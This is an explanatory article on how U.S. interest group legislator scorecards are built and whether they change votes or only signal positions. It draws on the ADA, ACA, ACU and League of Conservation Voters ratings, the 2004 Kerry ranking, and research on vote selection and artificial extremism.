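# Do interest group scorecards change how legislators vote on technology?

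## How legislator scorecards work and how to tell whether they change votes

A legislator scorecard is a published rating of how closely each lawmaker's record matches the positions of the group that issues it. Most scorecards in the United States are based on roll calls, which are votes that record each legislator's choice by name. A group picks some of the session's roll calls, marks each legislator's vote on them as right or wrong, and publishes the total as a percentage or letter grade. The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group, has published a scorecard since 1970. Unions, gun owners' groups, business lobbies and civil liberties groups also issue them, and groups focused on cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence have recently started to.

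A scorecard changes a vote if the legislator would have voted differently had the group not scored that vote. It serves as a signal if it tells other people about a position the legislator already holds. Every score is a signal to somebody, and donors and voters can find a scorecard useful enough to consult every year even if it changes no votes. A group deciding whether to fund a scorecard needs to know whether it would change votes or only provide a signal.

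### From roll call to grade

Interest groups grade only a small share of the roll calls Congress holds. Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and spending, reviewed all 1,021 floor votes in 2025 and chose 19 from the House and 17 from the Senate, according to its *2025 Scorecard Methodology*. The public employees' union AFSCME picks "a few" votes out of hundreds and aims to represent each lawmaker's position fairly on the issues its members care about, according to its *Legislative Scorecard*. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Congressional Scorecard Details Pro- and Anti-Civil Liberties Votes in Congress Since 2025* (2026) lists 12 House votes and 7 Senate votes that the group scored in 2025. One of those Senate votes was on the amendment that struck a ban on state AI regulation from that year's budget bill.

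Groups have wide discretion over which votes to score. NEA's *Scored Votes*, the 2025 list from the National Education Association, a teachers' union, includes six roll calls for each chamber, and not all of them are about education. One House vote concerned the right of police officers to carry concealed guns across state lines, and another concerned a requirement that voters prove their citizenship. Vote selection can also give a distorted picture of a legislator. Kisaalita (2020) examined three groups' choices over more than thirty years and found that they reflected the groups' own political motives.

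Before a roll call, a group may announce that it will or may score the vote, which is known in Washington as a key-vote alert. The NEA notifies members of Congress in writing whenever a pending vote "will or may be scored", which lets the union warn widely and decide later. Club for Growth sends alerts "whenever possible" but keeps the right to score unannounced votes too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is stricter and counts only recorded votes on which it has formally communicated its position. Advance notice matters because legislators can react to a grade only if they expect it. A legislator who has served a few terms can guess the teachers' union's position on school vouchers without a letter, but a letter gives researchers a date and a text to work with.

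Many groups also grade cosponsorship, which means formally adding one's name to another legislator's bill. In November 2007 the NEA wrote to members of Congress that their grades would depend partly on the bills they cosponsored, and listed 17 bills on the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal school-testing law, that would earn them credit. Education Week's *NEA Threatens Members With Bad Grades* (2007) reported the letter and confirmed it with the union. Grading cosponsorship is useful to groups because party leaders control which bills reach the floor. Wilson, explaining the Chamber's scorecard, noted that cosponsorship lets members earn credit for a bill that never comes to a vote. Heritage Action (2026), a conservative advocacy group, counted eight cosponsorships and twelve votes in its latest scorecard. LCV rarely scores cosponsorships, and does so mostly in years without a vote on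 some high priority.

Some groups grade more than floor votes. The NEA has also counted committee votes, behind-the-scenes advocacy and how accessible a member is to the union, though floor votes remain the largest single part of the grade. Nobody outside the union could recompute such a grade from public records.

The way a scorecard treats missed votes can change a member's score substantially. The ACLU's score is the percentage of the votes a member cast that match its position, so missed votes are left out (*How Your Elected Officials Are Voting on Key Legislation*, 2026). LCV counts a missed vote as a wrong one unless the member was away for a reason such as family or medical leave or a disaster in the district. If a House member sides with a group on six of twelve scored votes, opposes it on four and misses two without an excuse, the score is 60 percent under the ACLU's rule and 50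 percent under LCV's. In *"The Most Liberal Senator"?*, Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) used a case from the 2004 Democratic presidential primaries to show how much attention a rating can attract in politics even when its publisher has no policy agenda. A magazine had ranked John Kerry the most liberal senator after a year in which he missed many votes.

Groups then mostly calculate a score by dividing the number of votes a member cast their way by the number of votes scored. With 12 scored votes in the House and 7 in the Senate, one vote moves an ACLU score by about 8 points in the House and about 14 in the Senate. The ACLU singled out ten Republicans in Congress who had voted with it at least 25 percent of the time in 2025, a mark that a House member who cast all 12 votes reaches with three. Some groups add weights. Club for Growth gives more points to votes it thinks are more important,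 and LCV counted the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which included large climate spending, twice. At the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, voting makes up 80 percent of the annual score. Another 10 percent reflects how well members followed the Chamber's requests on cosponsorship, and the last 10 percent reflects how many bills from the other party they cosponsored. The Chamber ranks members against their own party on both of these parts, so a member's score can fall because party colleagues did better on them.

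A group can easily publish a scorecard with a press release and a website where people can look up their own representatives, but attaching consequences to the scores is harder. At AFSCME, the scorecard is "one of the key factors" in decisions on campaign support, endorsements and contributions from the union's political action committee. The union also weighs a legislator's leadership post, committee seniority and responsiveness to its lobbyists. Legislators presumably know that a committee chair with a mediocre score may therefore get more support from AFSCME than a backbencher with a perfect one.

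### How a score could change a vote

The explanation that groups give most often in public is that scorecards work through voters. Constituents see the score, a bad one loses the legislator support, and the legislator, foreseeing this, votes the group's way. This can work even if voters don't behave that way, as long as legislators believe they will. Grossman and Michelitch (2018) include this condition in their theory of scorecards, which holds that politicians will perform better if they have reason to believe that the published signal can significantly affect their re-election. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, doubt that voters draw the right conclusions from group ratings.

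There is also some reason to doubt that fear of voters changes many roll call votes. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025) used referendum results to measure what each district thought of a law, then checked how its legislator had voted on the same law. Across 4,192 votes on 33 laws in 10 states, legislators sided with the majority of their district 66 percent of the time. Their own ideology explained most of their voting, and constituent opinion came second. If fear of voters changed many votes, we would expect legislators in competitive seats or under heavy press attention to follow their districts more closely, but Matsusaka found no reliable sign that they did. These legislators were not necessarily facing scorecards, so the result doesn't settle the matter. But it makes another explanation look strong, which is that voters and parties select people who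 already hold certain views, and those people vote accordingly.

A low score threatens a legislator only to the extent that someone is able and willing to act on it. Legislators in safe seats have little to fear from the general election but may have much to fear from a primary challenger, and in a primary a small group with committed followers can matter more than its size suggests. David McIntosh, president of the Club for Growth's political action committee, told The Washington Times (2021) that the group looked at scorecards when it weighed challengers to sitting Republicans. But the same article reported that Elise Stefanik, whose record was tepid by conservative standards, rose to the third-ranking post among House Republicans because Donald Trump backed her. NOTUS later reported that conservatives once obeyed Heritage Action's key-vote alerts but now barely react to them, largely because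 of Trump's influence.

A member who depends on union contributions also has a reason to keep their AFSCME score high. But a union would give to legislators who already agree with it even if scores influenced no one, so the fact that high scorers receive more money is no evidence that the money changed their votes.

The last route is guidance, which works without fear. Legislators vote on many bills they have not read, and an overworked office can follow a notice from a group it trusts. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019), in *Cue-Taking in Congress*, report that professional staff in the House fell from 11,537 in 1985 to 7,703 in 2015. They collected nearly 100,000 "Dear Colleague" letters, in which members ask one another for support, and traced 6,633 bills that the letters promoted between 1999 and 2010. When a letter named an endorsement from a well-connected group, the bill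 tended to gain more cosponsors. One legislative director told them that industry backing was "the easiest way to get cosponsors". Later in the legislative process, a single endorsement had less direct effect, and the number of endorsing groups mattered more.

Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues mention a checkmark on a group's annual scorecard as one thing a member might hope to get by cosponsoring a bill. But their data concern endorsements, and groups may endorse bills that would have attracted cosponsors anyway. The grade also added nothing if an office only needed to learn what the farm bureau or the teachers' union thought, since it could have learned that from an ordinary letter. Cosponsorship is also easier to influence than a vote, because a member can withdraw from a bill and most bills never advance.

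Scores may simply signal legislators' positions rather than change votes through any of these routes. In the NEA's grades for 2019, 45 Democratic senators, two independents and one Republican received an A, while all 46 senators with an F were Republicans. In the House, Education Week (2020) counted nine Republicans with an A, up from eight in the previous Congress. Party alone would have predicted nearly every senator's grade. Brunell and colleagues (1999) note that scholars often use the ratings of two groups, one liberal and one conservative, to gauge a member's ideology. That use makes sense only if the ratings mostly reflect positions members already hold.

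### Why a close match between scores and votes proves nothing

A legislator's score is calculated from his votes, so a score of 95 and another vote for the group's position don't show that the group influenced him. If every senator decided each of seven scored votes by tossing a coin, each vote would still correlate with the resulting score at about 0.38, because each vote is one seventh of the score. The correlation is one divided by the square root of the number of votes, so with twelve votes it would be about 0.29. Real legislators are much more consistent than coin tosses. If one party always votes yes and the other always votes no, the correlation is 1, even if the group pressured no one.

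Taking the vote in question out of the score removes the double counting and leaves a deeper problem. Coates, in *Legislative voting and the economic theory of politics*, sets out an argument that the political scientists John Jackson and John Kingdon made about statistical models of this general form:

*vote on a bill = district characteristics + ideology + unmeasured influences*

Researchers can't observe ideology directly, so they use an interest group's score in their voting models instead. But the score is an average of other votes, and the unmeasured influences on those votes, such as a religious upbringing or a persuasive colleague, probably affected the vote being studied too. The score therefore captures part of their effect, so the model overestimates the effect of ideology and underestimates that of economic interests. Leaving ideology out also biases the estimates. Jackson and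 Kingdon concluded that no one could estimate such models meaningfully. Coates tries to avoid that conclusion by using a different model of how legislators choose.

The difficulty is especially awkward for scorecards because pressure from the group may be one of the unmeasured influences. A legislator who privately disagrees with the group but gives in on every vote scores 100, the same as one who agrees with it on everything.

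### Two votes in a chamber of 100

An invented example shows how a scorecard could matter a great deal but barely change the scores. In a legislature of 100 members, 46 always side with a group on the issues it cares about, 46 never do, and 8 are undecided. A bill that the group supports comes to the floor.

| | Always with the group | Undecided who join | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
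| Without advance notice | 46 | 3 | 49 | 51 | Bill fails |
| With advance notice | 46 | 5 | 51 | 49 | Bill passes |

Two changed votes turn defeat into victory but barely affect the scorecard. If the group scores twelve votes that year, the two members who moved gain about 8 points each, and the other 98 members' scores don't change. The chamber's average rises by less than a fifth of a point. The correlation between this vote and members' scores on the other votes doesn't reveal the change either. If the eight undecided members side with the group on half of those other votes, the correlation is 0.96 with or without notice. A researcher who had only the scores would see a polarized chamber in both cases.

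Some scored votes are this close. The NEA's list for 2025 includes a Senate amendment to remove a school voucher program from the budget bill, which failed on a 50–50 tie. One more vote in favor would have passed it. The bill passed the House 218 to 214. If two members had switched sides, the vote would have been tied, and a tie in the House defeats a bill. The NEA had given notice on these votes and lost, so a scored vote may be close even when the notice changed no one's vote.

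The example also shows how hard the effect is to detect. Suppose each undecided member has a three-in-eight chance of siding with the group whatever it announces. Five or more of the eight would then side with it by chance about one time in seven. A study would need around 60 decisions by undecided members with notice, and as many without, to distinguish a rate of three in eight from five in eight by ordinary statistical standards. In this chamber that means about eight roll calls of each kind, and researchers would have to identify the undecided members before they voted. Including the other 92 members would shrink the measured effect from 25 percentage points to 2.

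### What would count as evidence

Interest groups' own accounts seldom show whether their scorecards changed votes. The ACLU wrote that it was able to "move key members" in 2025 on transgender and immigrants' rights. That may well be true, but it credits its whole effort that year, which included 41 briefings, 12 lobby days, 206 meetings between constituents and congressional offices, and more than 56,000 constituent calls. It also reports that it helped stop five of six anti-immigrant bills and amendments from becoming law, but most bills in that Congress die whether or not a group works against them.

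A better test compares scored votes with similar votes that the group left unscored. If members who are close to the group side with it more often when it has announced that it will score the vote, on bills of the same kind and with equally narrow margins, the announcement may be the reason. This test depends on the votes being similar in other ways, and they may not be, because groups score votes that are already contentious and party leaders press their members hardest on many of the same ones. Harbridge-Young and Snead (2025), in *Interest Groups And Intra-Party Conflict On Scored Votes*, found that parties vote less cohesively when a group aligned with them scores a vote against the leadership's position. The groups may have pulled members away from their leaders, or they may have chosen to score votes on which the party had already split. Roberts and Bell (2008), in *Scoring the Senate*,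 addressed part of this problem by examining parties, elections and interest groups together.

Following the same legislator over time removes a large source of confusion, since a person's convictions and district seldom change in a week. Ideally, the record would show that a member publicly opposed a bill, received a notice from the group, and then voted in favor, with nothing else happening in between. Such records are rare, but researchers can approximate them on a large scale. Fowler (2026) did this for party leaders in *Do party leaders influence roll-call voting in congress?*, using some 14 million individual votes cast between 1941 and 2020. He compared how the same members voted under more moderate and more extreme leaders, and used the other party, whose leader had not changed at the same time, to account for shifts that affected everyone. Members cast more extreme votes under more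 extreme leaders. When Gerald Ford, a moderate, became leader of the House Republicans in 1965, even members who had opposed his bid shifted with the rest.

Applying Fowler's design to scorecards would require members who have reason to care about the group, perhaps because it has funded their campaigns, and members who don't. The researcher would measure how much the first set's support for the group's position rises from unannounced to announced votes, then subtract the rise among the second set. The difference estimates the effect of notice if, without the notices, both sets would have shifted equally between the two kinds of vote. That assumption fails if party leaders pressure the first set when the group sends its notices. This is a serious worry because Fowler's results suggest that leaders do change votes.

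A group could randomly choose which undecided members receive a notice, or which of its priority bills it announces in advance, and then compare the roll calls. With enough cases, random assignment would balance party pressure, conviction and district opinion between the two sides of the comparison. Grossman and Michelitch used random assignment to test a scorecard for local politicians in Uganda, so the idea is feasible. It would be harder in Congress because staff members talk, and an alert sent to some offices would soon reach the others. A group that believes its alerts work would also have to withhold some of them on bills it wants to win.

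## The ADA and ACA scores: how the choice of votes shapes a rating

Two groups did the most to make the percentage score the usual way of rating members of Congress: the liberal Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), founded in 1947, and the conservative Americans for Constitutional Action (ACA), founded in 1958. Labor unions had published voting records long before, but mostly as tables with a row for each legislator and a column for each vote. *More Than a Score* (Charnock 2018) uses the two groups' archives to trace how a single number replaced these tables and what the groups hoped to do with it.

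### From a table to a percentage

A table that describes each vote lets readers judge for themselves which votes matter, but a percentage leaves those descriptions out. In the early 1950s, the research director of a union political committee wrote that the most useful voting records had "a maximum number of votes" and a full description of each.

The ADA adopted percentage scores gradually. In a 1950 handbook, Thomas Amlie, a former congressman who had compiled voting records for the ADA's predecessor, described some House members as "from 95 to 100 per cent liberal". A 1953 press release gave percentages for state delegations in the House. By 1957 the ADA was calling the figure a "liberal quotient", and The New York Times adopted the term. According to The Washington Times (2006), the ADA customarily picked the 20 votes it considered most important each year and awarded five points for each.

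The ACA's first index, in 1960, was broader. It used 77 Senate votes going back to 1955 and 40 House votes going back to 1957, and had separate scores on subjects such as private markets versus government regulation. The ACA also reversed ADA scores to check its own estimates of how conservative a member was. In the same year Congressional Quarterly, a magazine about Congress, printed several groups' ratings side by side and calculated percentages for groups that had published only tables. Newspapers could now fit a voting record into a headline. A 1967 headline in the Dallas Morning News reported scores of 100 for two Texas Republicans and 0 for a Texas Democrat.

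These scores depended heavily on which votes a group picked. In 1942 the ADA's predecessor scored House members on 20 votes, ten of them on foreign affairs. In its 1944 edition, only three of the 18 votes were. By Charnock's calculation, the average score of House Democrats from the former Confederate states fell from 76 to 53 percent between the two editions. Georgia's average fell from 75 to 46 percent, although it had the same House members in both. Many Southern Democrats backed Roosevelt's foreign policy but opposed his labor laws, so their scores would have dropped even if their views had not changed. Some may also have moved to the right in those two years.

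### Scores meant to divide the parties

Scholars later used such ratings to measure ideology. Poole (1981), in *Dimensions of Interest Group Evaluation of the U.S. Senate, 1969-1978*, found that many groups' ratings of senators mostly reflected a single liberal–conservative dimension. Poole and Rosenthal (1984), in *The Polarization of American Politics*, measured polarization by using ratings from 1959 to 1980 to place senators on a line from about −1 for extreme liberals to +1 for extreme conservatives.

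Charnock argues that the ADA and ACA meant their scores to help create "the very phenomenon they have been used to measure". Both groups wanted one liberal party and one conservative party. A committee of the American Political Science Association had called for similar "responsible" parties in 1950, and Amlie complained in his handbook the same year that liberal Republicans strengthened their conservative colleagues. The groups used scores to decide which incumbents to help, but among incumbents with equal scores, the ADA favored Democrats and the ACA came to favor Republicans. In the 1964 elections the ACA helped 200 Republicans and 17 Democrats. A few months later its leader, Admiral Ben Moreell, told the trustees that its analysis of the scores encouraged hope of "a realignment of the Parties on the basis of conservatism versus modern liberalism". Another ACA official said the interim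 scores, published between the annual ones, were meant "to harass our opponents and compliment our boys".

This is good evidence of what the groups wanted, but much weaker evidence of what they achieved. Charnock acknowledges that the surviving records are too incomplete to establish how much the two groups polarized the parties. The ACA calculated that its success rate in elections was 74 percent in 1960, 73 percent in 1962 and 56 percent in 1964, but it mostly supported incumbents, who usually win anyway. It also had little money, spending $109,000 on direct campaign help in 1964 and typically about $1,500 on a House race. Over the same period, voters elected many new Northern liberals, and white Southerners began moving to the Republicans. The ACA's scores probably had little to do with either change.

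The plan could have worked without changing any legislator's vote, since activists and donors could use the scores to elect different people. But the ACA's correspondence contains a few hints that members thought about their scores when voting. Senator Allen Ellender of Louisiana wrote of the ACA's recommendations in January 1960 that he would "certainly bear them in mind" when the relevant bills came up. Senator Francis Case of South Dakota, who had scored 71 percent, asked for the ground rules because similar measures would probably come before the Senate again. Representative Wint Smith of Kansas argued back and accused the group of being willing to ruin his region's farmers. Case's letter is the most interesting, since a senator who only wanted to be polite would not need to know how the ACA had calculated his score. Still, none of the letters shows that anyone changed a vote.

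### How close votes make legislators look extreme

In 1982, the political scientist Linda Fowler studied how interest groups choose the votes they score. She argued that groups rate legislators to identify friends and expose enemies, and therefore pick votes that separate the two. *Pick Your Poison* (Kisaalita, 2020) reports that Fowler found groups concentrated on prominent roll calls, which weighted the ratings toward a small set of issues. The groups also changed their methods over time, so a legislator's scores from different decades may not be comparable. Fowler wrote that the overall result was "a picture of Congress that is quite polarized" (quoted in *The R² = .93*, Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues, 1999).

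James Snyder defined the problem more exactly in 1992 and called it artificial extremism. Groups tend to leave out votes on which nearly everyone agrees, since these do little to separate supporters from opponents. Snyder showed that this makes legislators look more extreme than they are.

Suppose four legislators stand at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point line, and the group that rates them stands at 10. Each vote has a cutpoint, the place on the line that divides legislators voting yes from those voting no. Anyone above the cutpoint votes with the group. If the group scores ten votes with cutpoints at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, the legislator at 2 is above two of the cutpoints and scores 20 percent. The others score 40, 60 and 80 percent, so the scores match the legislators' positions. The table compares this with three other ways of choosing votes.

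| Legislator's position | Ten cutpoints from 0.5 to 9.5 | The same votes without the unanimous ones | Ten cutpoints all between 4.5 and 5.5 | Ten cutpoints spread evenly between 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 67 | 100 | 20 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

Four of the original ten votes are unanimous. If the group leaves out only those four, the range of scores widens from 20–80 to 0–100, even though no legislator has changed position or changed a vote. If it instead scores only votes that split the four legislators evenly, the legislators at 2 and 4 get the same score, and the two in the middle end up 100 points apart despite agreeing on eight of the original ten votes.

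The example assumes, like the standard diagram in Voteview's *Geometry of Perfect One Dimensional Voting*, that everyone always votes according to their place on the line, which real legislators don't always do. But it still shows why a group that wants to influence legislation will tend to produce a poor measure of ideology. Such a group should score close votes, because one or two changed votes could alter the result. A scorecard of only close votes will then show two opposing camps, whether or not the group changed how anyone voted.

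Kisaalita found an example in the 2017 ratings of the American Conservative Union (ACU), which had begun rating Congress in 1971 and outlasted the ACA. In April 2017, the Senate took four votes in the process of confirming Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court. Three Democrats, Joe Manchin, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly, sided with nearly all Republicans on three of them. The ACU scored only the other vote, on a change to the Senate's rules that passed 52 to 48, strictly along party lines. Heitkamp and Donnelly scored 0 percent for the year, based on 21 votes, and Manchin scored 8 percent. The lowest-scoring Republican, Susan Collins, got 48 percent, and no senator scored between Manchin and Collins.

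DW-NOMINATE, a statistical method that places legislators on a line using nearly all their roll calls, put Manchin and Collins only 0.053 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of the 40-point gap between their ACU ratings therefore probably came from which votes the ACU chose to score.

### Telling friends apart

Although the choice of votes matters this much, rival groups hardly disagree about who is liberal and who is conservative. Brunell and colleagues compared ADA and ACU ratings from 1971 to 1996 and found a correlation of −0.93 in the Senate and −0.92 in the House, where −1 would mean that one rating could be calculated exactly from the other. Yet the groups scored almost entirely different votes. In 1995, only one of the ADA's 20 Senate votes was also on the ACU's list, and in the House the two groups shared four.

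The choice of votes therefore seems to affect the order of legislators much less than the distances between their scores. Brunell and colleagues argue that each group draws fine distinctions among its allies and puts its opponents together near zero. This can happen when all the cutpoints are on the group's own side of the line, as in the last column of the table above, where its two opponents both score 0 and its two allies score 20 and 60.

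The ADA's ratings fit this pattern well. House Republicans averaged about 17, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 19, while Democrats averaged about 64, with a standard deviation of 28. The ACU's ratings fit less well because its scores for House Democrats, although they peaked near zero, were slightly more spread out overall than its scores for Republicans.

The lowest scores support the argument better. The ACU gave House members a score of 0 1,031 times. If those members had all been perfect liberals, the ADA should have given them 100, but it did so only 18.5 percent of the time, and it gave fewer than half of them 90 or more. A zero from the ACU could therefore go to a very liberal Democrat or to one the ADA found unreliable. Most members with a zero from the ADA also fell short of a perfect ACU score, though 30 percent received one.

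Rating this way makes sense for a group that wants to pressure its allies. The ADA had little hope of changing a conservative Republican's vote and no need to know exactly how conservative he was. A list of Democrats who voted with it only two-thirds of the time was more useful to it.

Kisaalita later tested both ideas on the House from 1980 to 2017, and her results complicate both. She compared the votes chosen by the ADA and ACU with up to 20 votes a year that a statistical model identified as the most informative at different points on the ideological line. The groups' votes spread out their friends more than the model's votes did, as Brunell and colleagues would predict, but they also spread out their opponents more. On a scale from −2 to 2, the gap between the parties was 1.83 on the groups' votes and 2.07 on the model's, the opposite of what Snyder's argument suggests.

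Kisaalita concludes that artificial extremism is not a permanent feature of group ratings, and that the ADA and ACU now exaggerate differences within the parties. She may be right, but her benchmark makes the result hard to interpret. She used a model to find the 20 votes that divided legislators most cleanly, and in a period of strong parties those are likely to be party-line votes. Snyder instead compared ratings with legislators' true positions. A group's ratings could be less polarized than Kisaalita's 20 votes and still be more polarized than the legislators themselves.

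### Krehbiel's reply

Keith Krehbiel argued in 1994 that this bias would seldom lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. He was responding to a dispute about congressional committees. Some scholars believed that members with unusually strong views filled the committees, so that the agriculture committee, for instance, would be friendlier to farm subsidies than the House as a whole. Researchers had tested this with interest group ratings, and critics such as Snyder replied that the ratings could hide the difference. In the table's example, a committee made up of the legislator at 8 looks more extreme than the legislator at 6 if the group scores a wide range of votes, but both get 100 if it scores only close ones. Krehbiel analyzed the problem formally and found that artificial extremism does tend to hide such differences on average, but only slightly.

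Later evidence on the ratings as a whole mostly supports his view. Smith and Yanez Ruiz (2015), in *Single-Dimension Senatorial Scorecards*, collected nine groups' ratings of senators from 2007 to 2012. The groups worked on subjects as different as taxes, abortion and the environment, yet the weakest correlation between any two groups' ratings was 0.77 in absolute value. The ratings also matched DW-NOMINATE more closely than they once had. For the League of Conservation Voters, the absolute correlation rose from 0.65 in 1979–80 to 0.92. Smith and Yanez Ruiz conclude that the Senate itself is polarized, and that the groups are not making it look that way. When nearly every vote splits the parties, a group would find it hard to choose a set of votes that doesn't.

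The size of the bias also depends on the question a researcher asks. Brunell and colleagues estimated how strongly ideology predicts party loyalty, first with ADA scores alone and then using ACU scores to correct for errors in the ADA scores. The correction raised the estimate by about 11 percent, which would rarely change a researcher's conclusion. But individual scores can be badly off even when an average over thousands of them is nearly right. The errors are likely to be largest for members near the middle, such as Manchin, who are also the members whose votes a scorecard is most likely to change.

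### The "most liberal senator" of 2003

National Journal ranked John Kerry the most liberal senator in February 2004, when he was about to win the Democratic nomination for president. It gave him a composite liberal score of 96.5 for 2003, according to Government Executive's *Kerry rated most liberal member of Senate* (2004). His rival John Edwards came fourth with 94.5. Within days, a reporter raised the ranking at a Democratic debate, and Kerry called it "a laughable characterization". President Bush later cited it repeatedly in speeches and debates, as National Journal boasted in a 2008 email that Media Matters (2008) published.

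The magazine had used 62 votes, and Kerry had missed 37 of them while campaigning. The average senator missed about 3 percent. Clinton and colleagues reanalyzed the votes with a statistical model that gives each senator's score a margin of error. On the 25 votes Kerry cast, his record was indistinguishable from those of two other Democrats, Paul Sarbanes and Jack Reed. Clinton and colleagues put the chance that Kerry was the most liberal senator at 0.30 in one passage and 0.38 in another. They could not rule out that he was the 20th most liberal.

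A one-sided record makes the problem worse. If a student answers every test question correctly, the teacher knows the student is good but not how good, and the same is true of a senator who takes the liberal side on nearly every vote. More votes help if some of them divide the senator from his allies. Clinton and colleagues analyzed 498 votes from the previous Congress, of which Kerry had missed only 15, and ranked him the 16th most liberal senator, with a margin of error from 10th to 20th. Paul Wellstone of Minnesota was clearly first.

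The fewer votes a group scores, the more a rating can vary by chance. Suppose a senator takes the liberal side 80 percent of the time, and a group scores a random sample of his votes. As a rough estimate from simple sampling theory, his score would usually fall within about 4 points of 80 with 498 votes, 10 points with 62, 16 with 25, and 18 with the ADA's customary 20. A senator's ADA score could therefore rise from 75 to 85 in a year without any change in how he votes. The margin would be wider still in a new field such as AI if a group had only a few votes to score.

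These margins are valid only if the senator missed votes at random, and Kerry didn't. Candidates return to Washington when their party needs their vote or when their absence would embarrass them. In May 2003 Kerry rearranged the launch of his health care plan to vote against Bush's tax cut, which the five other members of Congress who were running also opposed. Party loyalty may explain such votes better than ideology does, and the other party's leaders can choose when to hold them. *Presidential Candidates*, a Brookings commentary written during the campaign, also pointed out that Kerry had attended very few votes on social issues.

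National Journal in effect ignored Kerry's absences. If it had used a simple percentage and counted missed votes as wrong, as the League of Conservation Voters usually does, he could not have scored above 40. Neither score is a good measure of how liberal he was.

UPI (2004) reported that by August the magazine was calling the label misleading, but Republicans had already been using it against Kerry for months. Four years later, National Journal ranked Barack Obama the most liberal senator of 2007, and the Republican National Committee issued a fact sheet about the ranking within hours, according to PolitiFact. Joshua Clinton told PolitiFact that such ratings could give "a good inkling" of whether someone was liberal or conservative, but could not determine their ideology precisely.

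## The League of Conservation Voters scorecard

The ADA and ACA rated members on politics as a whole, so their ratings were bound to follow party to some degree. The League of Conservation Voters rated members on a single subject, and for a while its scores followed party less closely. Marion Edey, a congressional aide, founded the group in 1970, according to Dykstra's *A League of their own*. Its scorecard for 1971–72 covered votes on clean water, the killing of marine mammals and supersonic aircraft, at a time when neither party had a settled position on the environment. Today a member's party predicts their LCV score to within a few points. LCV has also tried hard to change members' votes, once with an explicit threat days before a very close roll call.

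### Choosing the votes and using the scores

About two dozen experts from environmental and allied organizations propose the votes to be scored, and a committee of the League of Conservation Voters (LCV) board approves them. The panel wants votes that "help distinguish" members who work for environmental protection, and it normally leaves out consensus measures, according to LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard* (2010), which covers 2009 votes. Choosing votes this way makes artificial extremism more likely. The 2009 panel included someone from Republicans for Environmental Protection. The affiliations listed in LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard 2025* include People for the American Way, a liberal advocacy group, but no Republican organization.

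LCV has also broadened what it counts as an environmental vote. It scored a record 66 votes in 2025, 34 in the Senate and 32 in the House. Seven of the Senate votes concerned nominees, and one House vote concerned a bill to require proof of citizenship to register to vote, according to LCV's *2025 National Environmental Scorecard Highlights Congressional Republicans' Efforts* (2026). A Republican senator who supported solar power but routinely voted to confirm the president's nominees would have lost points for those votes.

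LCV warns members by letter that it may score a vote, but it doesn't commit to doing so. In February 2026 it told House members that it would "strongly consider" scoring votes on two election bills, in *LCV Opposes H.R. 7296, the SAVE America Act* (2026). That June it gave the same warning about a defense bill, in *Oppose the SAVE America Act & anti-environmental riders* (2026), and extended it to the rule, the procedural vote that sets the terms of debate and usually splits the House by party. LCV also keeps a public list of votes under consideration, but it makes its final choice after the session ends, so members know only that a vote may count against them when they cast it.

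LCV counts a vote of "present" or an unexcused absence as a wrong vote. Before 1987, it penalized absences much less. A member who voted LCV's way eight times and missed two votes without an excuse now scores 80. Under the old method, LCV would have started from 100, since all eight votes cast were right, and subtracted one to three points for each absence, giving a score between 94 and 98. Lifetime scores pool every vote a member has faced, so years with more votes count for more. In a long-serving senator's lifetime score, the 34 votes of 2025 weigh about three times as much as the 11 votes of 2009.

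Bloomberg Government's *Conservation Group Rates Lawmakers Amid Energy Policy Debates* describes the scores as a key data point when LCV decides which incumbents to help or oppose. LCV has said it weighs recent and lifetime scores alongside a candidate's viability, vulnerability and record of environmental leadership. It also publishes the Dirty Dozen, a list of candidates it considers unfit for national office. A low score alone can't put someone on that list, because 21 senators and more than 150 House members scored zero in 2025. A senator who scores zero but holds a safe seat probably has little to fear from the list.

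### How much of a score is party

In 1980 House Democrats averaged 54 on the scorecard and House Republicans 37, according to Dykstra's *Keeping score on the environment*. Newt Gingrich, later the Republican Speaker, scored 50 that year, and Al Gore scored 35. By 2000 the party averages were 77 for Democrats and 17 for Republicans. In 2016 House Democrats averaged 94 and House Republicans 5, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*. The 2025 edition gives an average for each state's senators. These figures imply an average of about 96 for Senate Democrats, including the two independents who caucus with them, and about 3 for Senate Republicans. Susan Collins had the highest Republican score, 31.

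The gap between the parties' scores was modest in the early 1970s, according to *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018). Most members had mixed records. Many Southern and Western Democrats voted against LCV's position, and a fair number of Northeastern Republicans voted for it.

LCV scores different votes each year, so small changes from one year to the next mean little. Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans* counted 46 Republican senators with a zero in 2017. *Gap widens between Dems, GOP in new green scorecard* (Cama, 2024) counted 11 in 2023, and there were 21 in 2025. Republican senators surely didn't change their minds about the environment that quickly. But the choice of votes can't plausibly explain why the gap between the parties grew from 17 points to about 90.

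Some of the growth in the gap might reflect where the parties now win. Republicans used to hold more seats in the Northeast, and Democrats held most of the South, including oil-producing areas. If each party has simply ended up with the voters who suit it, the gap would reflect differences between districts more than the effect of party. To separate the two, researchers need to compare Democrats and Republicans who represent similar voters.

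Kim and Urpelainen (2017), in *The Polarization of American Environmental Policy*, used close elections to separate the effect of a legislator's party from that of the voters. Their method, regression discontinuity, compares Democrats who barely won with Republicans who barely won. A district that elects a Democrat with 50.3 percent of the vote is probably much like one that elects a Republican with 50.3 percent, since turnout or a late scandal could have changed either result. If the two winners then vote differently on the environment, their voters are unlikely to be the reason. The data cover 499 Senate votes and 739 House votes that LCV tracked from 1971 to 2013, with 368,974 individual choices by legislators.

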